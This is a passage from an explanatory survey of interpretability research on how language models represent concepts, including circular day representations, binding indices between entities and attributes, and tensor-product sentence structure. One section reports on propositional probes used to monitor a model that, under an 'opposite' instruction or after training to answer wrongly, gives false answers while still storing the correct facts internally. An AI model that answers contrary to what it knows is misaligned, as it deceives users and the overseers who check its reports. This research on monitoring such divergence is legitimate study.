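In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues changed the state at the token for the starting day or month. They trained a linear probe to find the state's position on the circle, moved that position to another day, and replaced the rest of the state with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral 7B, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle and found that the angle determined which day the model used.

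*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to calculate months, whereas the results above suggested that the models rotate along the circle to add days. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. At the last token of the prompt, it combines the two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears only from about layer 22.

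The researchers confirmed this by copying part of the state from the August prompt into an ordinary addition prompt, which made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month prompts, this produced the expected sum (or the sum plus 100) in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a twelve-month circle.

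The addition involves circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 or 12. The same 28 neurons compute the sums for numbers, days, months and hours. Feucht and colleagues could change the answers by moving the model's position on these circles, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, so later layers probably also use other information.

The 2024 interventions still show that the circle can determine which day a model starts from, but they don't show how the model gets from that day to the answer.

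### A continuous ring or seven points

If the circle is continuous, a position between Monday and Tuesday should have a meaning too. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a day's representation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along the ring in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged the model's layer 28 states for each answer day and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months. When they measured the distances between states in a straight line instead, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. Steering along the curve through the states moved the prediction through the days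 in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours.

A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle. Its midpoint is (0.05, 0.22), near the centre, where the state barely specifies a day. A path around the circle ends at the same point, so the choice of path matters only for steering that stops partway.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim reported in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026) that the positions between days have little meaning. They steered along the ring at layer 2, much earlier than Wurgaft and colleagues had. The output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly in between. The later layers of Llama-3.1-8B were 3.7 times as sensitive to small steps along the ring between days as to small steps at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral-7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues argue that steering at layer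 28 looks smooth because that layer is close to the output, so changes in the state change the word scores fairly directly.

They then tested whether the positions between days represent anything. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute, while an equally large step off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that were uncertain between two days mostly moved the state towards the centre of the ring, not from one day to the other.

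The evidence therefore favours seven separate states in a circular order. Seven exact points are reducible by the strict 2024 definition, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the cases. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model naturally uses. The result may not apply to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

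### A circle is still a sum

A defender of the bag-of-concepts assumption can reply that Tuesday's contribution, 0.62u + 0.78w, is a weighted sum of two fixed directions, and that dot products with u and w recover both weights. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They reject only the claim that every concept is one-dimensional.

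Gupta and colleagues' data also support additivity. They took about 33,000 web excerpts that ended in a day and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together, as expected if the text and the day each add their own vector. The typical spread among states for the same day was 0.65 times the ring's radius, and subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced it to 0.23.

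So additivity largely holds, but not all of the other claims do. If the concept is "day of the week", it has no single direction, and its two weights aren't independent. The weight on u is −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, so it isn't enough to identify the day. If the concepts are the seven individual days, each can have its own direction, but switching one on means switching the others off. The directions also overlap, with a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours.

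An SAE will tend to describe the circle with one latent per day, because it can then rebuild any day with a total activity of 1. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart could cover the circle too, but they would need a total activity of up to 2. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a list of seven separate days, which looks like a bag of concepts and hides the order of the days.

### What a "Monday" direction does

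Suppose a researcher computes a "Monday" direction by subtracting the average state for the other six days from the average state for Monday. The seven points on the circle add up to zero, so the average of the other six is −1/6 times Monday's position. The difference is 7/6 times Monday's position, or about (1.17, 0). If the comparison texts mentioned no day, the difference would also include whatever all seven days have in common.

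The direction can detect Monday. Its dot product is 1.17 with Monday, 0.73 with Tuesday and Sunday, and negative with the other days, so any cutoff between 0.73 and 1.17 works. But the effect of adding the vector to a state depends on the day that the state already represents:

| Starting day | After adding the vector | Nearest day | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (2.17, 0) | Monday | 2.17 |
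| Tuesday | (1.79, 0.78) | Monday | 1.95 |
| Wednesday | (0.94, 0.97) | Tuesday | 1.36 |
| Thursday | (0.27, 0.43) | Tuesday | 0.51 |

Adding the "Monday" direction to a state representing Wednesday or Thursday gives a state closest to Tuesday. Adding twice as much moves the Thursday state closest to Monday, but puts it 1.5 times the normal distance from the centre. Giving each day a perpendicular direction wouldn't fix this, because adding Monday to Thursday would then give a state that represents both days at once.

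A more reliable way to change the day is to subtract the average activation for the current day and add the average for the target day, as Gupta and colleagues did. The researcher has to know the current day, because the vector from Thursday to Monday differs from the one from Tuesday to Monday.

### Curved concepts in SAEs

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* extends the additive formula to curved concepts:

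h = b + f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here each m is a position on a manifold, which is a curve or surface with few dimensions, and f converts that position into a vector. The ordinary formula is the special case where every manifold is a straight ray. Ages, temperatures and colours formed curved shapes in Llama-3.1-8B.

An SAE can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that together span it, or it can divide the manifold into patches with different latents for each. SAEs did some of both in the experiments. One latent might therefore respond only to temperatures around 20 degrees, and steering with it could push the state off the curve. The researchers recovered the groups in artificial data with known manifolds by looking for latents that were active together more or less often than chance would predict. They argue that comparing the latents' directions, as in the 2024 search,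 isn't always enough.

### Regions instead of directions

The region-based method of Shafran and colleagues, a mixture of factor analysers, describes a state as

h ≈ μ + Wz

where μ is the centre of the region that the state most likely belongs to, W contains ten directions specific to that region, and z holds the state's positions along them. Shafran and colleagues fitted models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, one region was for the word "National". Its centre promoted words such as "Museum" and "Institute", while its local directions separated sports leagues from government committees.

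One benchmark tests whether a method can find and change the part of a state that represents an entity's continent. On Gemma-2-2B, the region-based method scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for SAEs and 84.2% for the best supervised method. The regions' centres were enough for geographical facts, but on a multiple-choice task, removing the local directions lowered the score from 80% to 39%.

The researchers also counted 96% of the regions' contributions as interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs, but they used different tests. For a region's local part, people judged whether nearby states had a common theme. For SAEs, a language model checked whether each latent's published description matched the text, so an inaccurate description could count against an interpretable latent.

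To steer with a region, the researchers move the state h part of the way towards the region's centre μ, replacing h with (1 − α)h + αμ. A large enough α brings the state close to the target from any starting point, which solves the problem of turning Thursday into Monday, but it also removes the same share of everything else in the state. Another drawback of describing states by region is that concepts that combine freely need either a region for each combination or a place among the ten local directions, whereas a sum can reuse the same directions in every combination.

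Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, treat each dense cluster of states as a concept. In a typical layer of the models they tested, only about 45% of tokens were in any cluster. They used the clusters to measure how similar layers and models are. They compared this method with other similarity measures but not with SAEs, so their results don't show whether clusters describe a single state better than SAE latents do.

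### Hierarchies with their own subspaces

Concepts can also constrain each other through a hierarchy, since anything in Japan is also in Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies hierarchies in five domains: places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. One chain of places runs from Osaka to Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. For each level of each domain, the paper approximates the model's computation from child to parent with a linear map, then inverts the map to get a direction for each parent.

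They tested these directions on branches of the hierarchy left out of training, such as Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the domain, while the average of the children's states did so in 29% to 47%. Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the model favour the new parent in 35% to 67% of cases, compared with 5% to 42% for the averages.

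The maps worked best when they used only 150 to 250 dimensions, although the models' states have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. Each domain had its own subspace, but the hierarchies in these subspaces had similar shapes. Each parent can therefore have its own direction, but a map learned from places doesn't necessarily work for animals.

Reading each level separately can also give impossible combinations. The method classified a dolphin as a cetacean but then as a fish, and placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice test, so these contradictions probably come from the separate readings rather than from facts missing from the model.

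## How models record which attribute belongs to which entity

Swapping the cities in "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome" changes where each person lives but not which people and cities are mentioned. A bag of concepts for either version contains Alice, Bob, Paris and Rome, so a model that stored nothing else would have to guess where Bob lives. Language models answer such simple questions almost perfectly, so they must also record which city goes with which person.

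### Content plus an index

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models mark each pair with an abstract label, which they call a binding ID. It works like a cloakroom ticket, whose number means nothing except that it matches the number on one coat. In the example, the process has four steps:

1. The model assigns index 0 to the first pair and index 1 to the second, whoever the people are and wherever they live.
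2. At the token "Alice", the state contains a content vector for Alice plus an index vector for 0. At "Bob", it contains a content vector for Bob plus an index vector for 1.
3. The states at "Paris" and "Rome" likewise contain a content vector for the city plus an index vector for 0 or 1.
4. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds Bob's index and retrieves the city with the matching one.

Leaving out the baseline and everything else in the state, we can write this as

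state at a name = f(name) + b(k)
state at a city = g(city) + c(k)

where k is the index. The vectors b(k) and c(k) don't have to be equal, as long as later layers treat them as a match.

In a toy version, two entries of each state hold the index, which is (1, 0) for the first pair and (0, 1) for the second. Using only these entries, the dot product of Bob's state with Rome's is 1, and with Paris's it is 0. Swapping the two cities' index vectors gives Paris (0, 1) and Rome (1, 0), so Bob now matches Paris, although the content at every position is unchanged.

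### Swapping the indices

Feng and Steinhardt ran their main tests on the 30-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA. In a typical passage, Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model had to link Bob to Thailand and recall that its capital is Bangkok.

In the first experiment, researchers replaced the states at one country's token with states from another country's token in a different passage. The model then gave the new country's capital when asked about the first person, and its answer about the second person stayed the same. So the model can still use the content and index copied from another passage, provided that the index is the same.

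To test whether the model matched people and countries by where they appear in the text, the researchers changed tokens' apparent positions without changing their states. This is possible because LLaMA applies position information inside its attention layers instead of storing it in the state. Moving the two names past each other barely affected the answers. Moving the countries made the model slightly more likely to answer with whichever one appeared later, regardless of whom it belonged to.

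To swap the indices directly, they averaged the states at each country over 500 samples and subtracted the first country's average from the second's. Averaging cancels out the countries' content, so the difference is c(1) − c(0). They added this vector at the first country and subtracted it at the second, and did the same for the names. The table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the originally correct capital to the other one, after a correction for its general preference for later items.

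| Index vectors swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one made the model give the other person's city, and swapping both restored the original answer. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. If the swaps had only damaged the states, accuracy would have fallen towards 50%, and swapping both would have done more damage than swapping one.

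The index vectors also worked in passages other than those used to measure them. In passages with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the original indices and added ones measured on another task. Accuracy on the capitals task was 71% with indices from sentences about coloured shapes, 88% with the task's own indices, and about 30% with none. The swaps worked in both the LLaMA and Pythia families, and better in larger models.

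A model doesn't need an abstract index for every kind of binding. In one multiple-choice task, the prompt listed the options before the question, and a 13-billion-parameter model called Tulu stored each option's letter together with its text. Copying the states at the last token of "Negative" and the space after it from one prompt to another was nearly enough to reverse which letter the model matched to each option, even though those tokens were the same in both prompts.

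### A sum that still records the pairs

The state at "Paris" is the sum of a content vector and an index vector, so additivity holds. But the claim of no binding fails, because the states together record that Paris goes with Alice. Adding "index 0" and "index 1" to the list of concepts would not capture this pairing, because the list for the whole passage would contain Alice, Bob, Paris, Rome and both indices whether Alice goes with Paris or with Rome.

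Keeping a separate list for each token helps only if we compare the lists. In "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome", the state at "Paris" contains Paris and index 0. It contains the same things in "Bob lives in Paris, Alice lives in Rome". If the index is the only record of binding, we can't tell from that state alone who lives in Paris, so we have to find the name whose index matches.

Averaging the states over the passage removes the information altogether. Write the sum over the four names and cities as

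f(Alice) + f(Bob) + g(Paris) + g(Rome) + b(0) + b(1) + c(0) + c(1)

This sum is the same regardless of which person lives in which city. A probe trained on averaged states could therefore detect all four concepts perfectly but learn nothing from these vectors about how they are paired.

Comparing two indices also differs from reading a concept with a linear probe, because it multiplies parts of two states instead of taking the dot product of one state with a fixed vector. Attention already does this when it selects which earlier tokens to draw on by taking dot products between vectors computed from different positions. Feng and Steinhardt suspected that certain attention heads compare the indices, but they did not identify those heads.

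### Turning concepts into statements

If a researcher can read both the concepts and the indices, it should be possible to recover complete statements. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried this with Tulu-2-13B, a version of LLaMA-2 trained to follow instructions. Each passage described two people, with a country, a favourite food and an occupation for each. The method has three steps:

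1. At each token, four probes look for a name, a country, a food or an occupation. Each probe uses difference-of-means directions and reports nothing if every reading is below a threshold.
2. For each country, food or occupation, the method compares the state at that token with the state at each name, using only the part of the state that holds the index. It then picks the closest name.
3. The kind of attribute determines the statement. If the name is Greg and the attribute is Peru, the result is LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

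The names and attributes in the experiment allow 4,260 different statements, but the probes need only 131 concept directions and one way of comparing indices. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits this compositional design with partly overcoming the limits of earlier probes, which were far from able to find unanticipated propositions. The method still can't detect a food or relation that isn't on its lists.

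The comparison was the hardest part to build because averaging states gives only the differences between indices, not how a name's index relates to a place's. Feng and colleagues first erased the indices by moving the two names' index vectors to their midpoint and doing the same for the countries, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance. They then used a matrix of second derivatives, called a Hessian, to find which pairs of small changes, one at a name and one at a country, would together make the correct answer more likely. They kept the 50 strongest of the state's 5,120 dimensions.

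They built the probes from simple template sentences and tested them on stories GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. In some tests, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the passage. In another, they trained the model to answer questions about Spanish text incorrectly. The table compares the probes with the model's answers to direct questions. Overlap is the number of statements that appear in both the true and reported lists, divided by the number of distinct statements across the two lists.

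| Passages | Overlap: answers | Overlap: probes | All six correct: answers | All six correct: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 97% |
| English stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 93% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 | 40% | 26% |
| Templates, "opposite" instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 | 7% | 98% |
| English stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 | 6% | 24% |
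| Spanish stories, model trained to answer incorrectly | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0% | 9% |

Getting five of the six statements right gives an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71. After the harmful training, the probes therefore usually got most of the facts right, even though none of the model's answers were correct. But they recovered all six in only 9% of passages, so someone monitoring the model could not safely rely on any single statement.

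These results show that a model can store information from a passage correctly and still answer incorrectly. This is less surprising for the "opposite" instruction, which tells the model how to answer and doesn't dispute the facts. The tests also don't include an attacker trying to fool the probes. The researchers also tested passages in which people's genders went against occupational stereotypes. Both the answers and the index comparison were less accurate on these passages, though the comparison was less biased than the answers. Some of the bias apparently affected the binding itself, and a probe that reads the binding will repeat that error.

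To test what the index adds, the researchers replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones. The overlap on the template passages fell from 0.99 to 0.33, though the concept probes were still almost perfect. If we knew all the attributes, as in a bag of concepts, but guessed whom each belonged to, we would score about the same, because we would get three of six right on average, and three correct statements give an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33.

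### Longer lists

With three people, the comparison no longer clearly separated the second from the third, although swapping their indices still changed the model's answers. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that the models themselves can't rely on a single index in longer lists.

One of their passages is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In a second passage, Ann is the second person and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the state at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model looks up the answer. The new answer depends on what the copied state contains:

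| Mechanism | Information in the copied state | Answer in the first passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the token "pie" | Pie |

All three mechanisms affected the answers. The positional mechanism resembles the indices 0 and 1 because it depends on a pair's place in the list, not on how many tokens come before it. With 20 groups of entities, it was reliable at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2-2B. When it failed, the model often chose an item from a nearby group.

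Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the mechanisms work together by fitting a formula that adds up a score from each. The formula's predicted probabilities scored about 0.95 for similarity to Gemma's, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

The lexical mechanism also affects what we can expect to find at a single token. A transformer's attention only covers the current and earlier tokens, so the state at "tea" can include information about Tim, but not the reverse. If the state at "Paris" includes information about Alice in this way, a concept list for "Paris" could suggest that the two go together, but a list for "Alice" could not. When asked who loves tea, the model has to retrieve the earlier item, and it then relies more on the reflexive mechanism.

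The researchers also put filler sentences between the pairs. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first pair. They suggest this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Two indices for one attribute

A single index for each person can't distinguish between several attributes of the same kind. Suppose Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm. An index that links both cities to Sean doesn't show which one is his birthplace. The propositional probes can't show this either, because they turn every country into a statement about where someone lives and never read the relation from the model's activations.

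Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that models give each attribute two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. Together, the indices locate the attribute in a grid:

| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity 1: Sean** | Phoenix | Perm |
| **Entity 2: Jose** | Austin | Berlin |

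The two numbers follow the order in which the text introduces the entities and relations. The researchers took states at the attribute tokens from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used regression to find directions that predict the numbers. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The states formed a grid when plotted along the two main directions. The results were similar in Qwen3-8B.

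They then asked questions of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" To answer "Berlin", the model can take the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose". Shifting the relation index at the example city by one step made the original answer less likely and the attribute in the next column more likely. Large changes along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while changes along random directions had little effect.

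The grid is compatible with additivity, because moving down a row adds roughly one vector and moving across a column adds another. But the effect of one index on the answer depends on the other. Moving from Sean to Jose changes the answer from Phoenix to Austin in the birthplace column, and from Perm to Berlin in the home column. This interaction arises when the model looks up the answer, so a test that only checks the state for a product term would miss it.

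Dai and colleagues chose this unusual question format because a direct question such as "Jose is now living in?" would let the model find the answer by matching words in the passage. Their experiments therefore show that models can use the grid, but don't show how much models rely on it when an easier method is available.

### Two entities at one token

So far, each token has stored information mainly about its own pair. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether the state at one token can describe two entities at once. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as brave, calm or honest. They trained a probe on Qwen3-32B's states at the full stops to predict the traits of all the characters introduced up to that point.

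Their probe contains four linear classifiers, called slots, each with its own learned direction for every trait. Another part of the probe selects which slots to use for each character at each token. The researchers did not assign meanings to the slots, but one came to read the current character's trait and another the previous character's. The probe was nearly perfect for the current character and accurate for the previous one. It was less accurate for earlier characters, except the first, whose trait remained readable long afterwards.

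The directions in these two slots were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. This contradicts the claim that each concept has one direction, because "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" have different directions. Having separate directions also lets a sum of them record who has which trait. If Alice is brave and Bob, who comes next, is calm, the state in Bob's description can be the sum of "previous is brave" and "current is calm". The same scheme would work for the duck and the capybara, and tensor products extend it to any set of roles.

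A probe for bravery trained only on the character being described would probably miss the bravery of the previous one. A difference of means computed over both cases would blend two directions. The same two slots appeared in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and neither slot was permanently tied to one speaker. A direction that a researcher labels "the user is honest" might therefore represent the honesty of whoever the current text describes.

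A probe can also read a trait from a state even if the model doesn't use it there. The model used the previous-character slot to answer who came after Alice and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. It used only the current-character slot to answer whether anyone in the story was tall, although a linear probe could read the answer from both slots.

This limitation causes errors when a sentence puts two relations on one word. One prompt begins "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food" and then says that Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks. The token "food" has to record both that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it. Most of the models Bogdan and Lindsey tried, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, did badly when asked what Bob prepares. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle such questions, and the researchers speculated that newer models might have better binding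 mechanisms.

Even if a model stores two entities at one token, it may not store a whole situation there. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes to look for a record of several boxes and their changing contents in Llama-3.1-70B, and found no consistent record of the overall situation in the final token's state. The model might store it in a form that those probes can't read. But a transformer can also attend to earlier tokens to retrieve a particular fact, so it has less need to gather every fact in one place. A researcher who reads only the final token could miss relations that the model can still use.

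### An index with no name

Even at the right token, the usual methods for finding concepts are poorly suited to finding an index. People or language models name an SAE latent by looking for what the texts that activate it have in common. A latent for index 1 might be active on "Bob", "Rome", "blue" and "circle" in different passages. These words have only one thing in common, which is that each belongs to the second pair in its passage, and this is easy to miss in a list of short excerpts. The Jacobian lens has a related limitation because it labels every direction with a vocabulary token, and no token means "belongs with whatever else has this index".

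Balanced data can also hide the index. If Paris appears equally often in the first and second pairs, and so do the cities in the comparison texts, the index cancels in a difference of means for Paris, which is what a researcher looking for the concept of Paris wants. If the data is not balanced, some of the index remains in the result. Suppose Paris is in the first pair in 80% of its passages and the other cities are in the first pair in 30% of theirs, and that all of these cities are otherwise in the second pair. The direction for Paris then includes half of c(0) − c(1), and the researcher would see nothing in the direction to indicate that part of it concerns order.

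Researchers can measure only the difference between index vectors, because adding the same vector to c(0) and c(1) and subtracting it from every city's content vector leaves all the states unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt also found that the indices form a continuous space rather than a fixed set of symbols. When they replaced LLaMA-13B's index vectors with many different linear combinations of them, including some with negative weights, the model still answered correctly as long as the two pairs' indices were far enough apart. When the indices were close together, accuracy fell to around 50%. An SAE might divide this space among several latents, each active on only some of the pairs.

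Finding an index therefore takes some idea of what it does. Feng and Steinhardt sorted the tokens by their order in the passage, and the propositional-probe team looked for changes that restored the correct answers. Training on labelled examples didn't work as well. One method used passages about two people to learn a subspace that could swap their attributes, but it couldn't swap those of the second and third people in longer passages. When the researchers used the subspace's 50 dimensions for the propositional probes, the overlap on the template passages was 0.35, barely better than with random dimensions.

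## Sentences as sums of role-filler pairs

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so adding up one vector per word gives the same state for both. Binding identifiers can distinguish the sentences by matching one token's state with another's. But a model may also store a whole sentence in a single state, for example at the full stop, and that vector must then encode which animals do the chasing.

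The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced tensor product representations (TPRs) for this purpose in 1987. A TPR treats a sentence as a set of fillers (cats, chase, dogs) in roles (subject, verb, object). Each filler and role has its own vector. The tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a table of each entry of f multiplied by each entry of r. Adding the tables for all the pairs gives the representation of the sentence.

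### Binding and unbinding by hand

Suppose the vectors are (1, 2) for cats, (3, 1) for dogs, (1, 0) for subject and (0.6, 0.8) for object. We leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. In the calculation below, each pair of brackets holds one row of a two-by-two table.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject pair | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 0), (1, 0) |
| Object pair | (1.8, 2.4), (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8), (1.2, 1.6) |
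| Sum | (2.8, 2.4), (2.6, 0.8) | (3.6, 0.8), (2.2, 1.6) |

The two sums differ, whereas adding the word vectors alone gives (4, 3) for both sentences.

Recovering a filler from the sum is called unbinding. To find the subject, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. That vector is (1, −0.75), which also separated "cat" from "happy" in the earlier example. Its dot products with the two rows for "cats chase dogs" are 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 and 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, which together form (1, 2), the vector for cats. The corresponding vector for the object is (0, 1.25), which gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

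A model's state is a vector and not a table, so researchers add a final step. They write the table's entries in one line, multiply by a matrix W and add a baseline b:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

W can stretch, rotate or compress the result, so the pattern need not be visible in any single entry of the state.

### Matrix binding

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simpler scheme that keeps the state the same size as the word vectors. It represents an ordered pair as r = Ax + By, where x is the subject's vector, y is the object's vector, A and B are fixed matrices, and r is the resulting state.

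If A leaves a vector unchanged and B rotates it by a quarter turn, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), then "cats chase dogs" is (1, 2) + (−1, 3) = (0, 5), and "dogs chase cats" is (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2). The order now matters, but the second result is identical to the vector for cats alone, because two numbers can't store two arbitrary pairs of numbers. This is less of a problem in thousands of dimensions with few active concepts. Random rotations send concept directions to new ones that are nearly perpendicular to the old, so a dot product with the rotated direction can still read each concept approximately. However, interference increases because every concept now has two directions. A full tensor product avoids the interference, but if each filler and role vector has 4,096 entries, the product has almost 17 million.

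Once W has compressed the table to the size of a state, the tensor product and matrix binding are hard to tell apart. For a fixed role, W(f ⊗ r) is some matrix applied to f, so the formula amounts to matrix binding with one matrix per role. The tensor product restricts those matrices only if there are more roles than entries in a role vector.

Transformers have the parts that matrix binding needs, since an attention layer multiplies information from earlier tokens by a matrix before adding it to the current state. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu et al., 2024) found that the attention matrices in the smallest GPT-2 consist of nearly perpendicular vectors, as binding and unbinding would require. This makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show what information the model binds.

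### Fitting the equation to a network

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks store structure in this form. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
2. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the network's own states.
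3. The researchers put the equation's output in place of those states and count how often the rest of the network still produces the entire correct answer.

Success isn't guaranteed, because the equation is restrictive. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, the state for the list Q M Z, minus the state for Q S, plus the state for V S, must equal the state for V M Z.

They started with small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, replacing the networks' states with the equation's outputs gave an average accuracy of at least 97% in all 12 combinations of design and task. Giving every letter the same role, which makes the equation a bag of letters, worked poorly. But the bag worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which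 doesn't depend on their original order. So whether a bag describes a network adequately can depend on its task.

### Seven language models

A language model has a state for every token, so the team had to choose which token's state to study. They used the state at the full stop, the earliest position where a model can have information about the complete sentence. They studied five layers in each of seven models: Gemma-3-27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20B, Pythia-12B, Qwen3-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B.

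To check that the full stop's state stores the sentence at all, they trained a separate decoder to write out the sentence from that state alone. The decoder made no mistakes on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It typically got every word right in over 85% of lists of three to five nouns and in over 50% of longer sentences with varied grammar.

Next, they gave the decoder the equation's output instead of the real states. Accuracy stayed perfect on the simple sentences, with subject, verb and object as the roles. On lists, using positions counted from both ends as the roles worked about as well as the real states. These positions worked much better than grammatical roles on the varied sentences, which suggests that full stops mainly store word order.

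The decoder was often more accurate on the equation's output than on the model's real states, even though it had been trained on the real states. On varied sentences at GPT-OSS's middle layer, its accuracy was 96% on the equation's output and 71% on the real states. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's states are noisy versions of an exact structure. But the equation is given the correct words and positions, so it can also restore words that the state has lost. The 96% therefore does not measure how much of the sentence the model stores.

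### Replacing states during a task

A separate decoder might use information that the model itself ignores. The researchers therefore let GPT-OSS produce the answers on six tasks after replacing its states at all 25 layers for every token that varied between prompts. They tested only one model because this took over 3,000 hours on high-end GPUs.

| Domain | Task | GPT-OSS's accuracy with its own states |
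|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Solve problems such as 7 + −6 × 3 | Above 96% |
| Logic | Choose the first of four conclusions that follows from two premises | 76% |
| Code | Predict the result of running one of two functions on one of two lists | Above 96% |
| Language | Turn an active sentence into a passive one | 94% |
| Language | Change the past tense to the present | Above 96% |
| Language | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | Above 96% |

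With the best set of roles, the average accuracy after replacement was within 2.36% of the model's own in every domain, and the gap was largest in arithmetic.

In this set of roles, each state contains the current token and all earlier ones. A token's role in a state combines its own position in the problem's structure with the position of the current token. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" therefore has one role in the state at "poet", the word it describes, and another in the state at "spy". This set of roles did better on all six tasks than either a bag of words or versions in which each state contained only the current token.

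The researchers had to supply the structure of every problem, such as which letter is second in the list called x. The equation uses this full structure at every layer, including early ones where the model may not have computed it yet. The fit shows that the model's later computation can run on states of this form, but not how the model builds them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the model computes tensor products.

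### Moving "clever"

If a state is a sum of pairs, changing one pair should change the model's answer in a predictable way. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", "clever" is an adjective attached to the subject. To attach it to the object, we subtract one pair and add another:

new state = old state − W(f_clever ⊗ r_subject adjective) + W(f_clever ⊗ r_object adjective)

The model should then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Under the equation, later states also contain traces of "clever", so the researchers edited every state that should contain it. The table gives results for several kinds of edit.

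| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective to the other noun | 98.0% |
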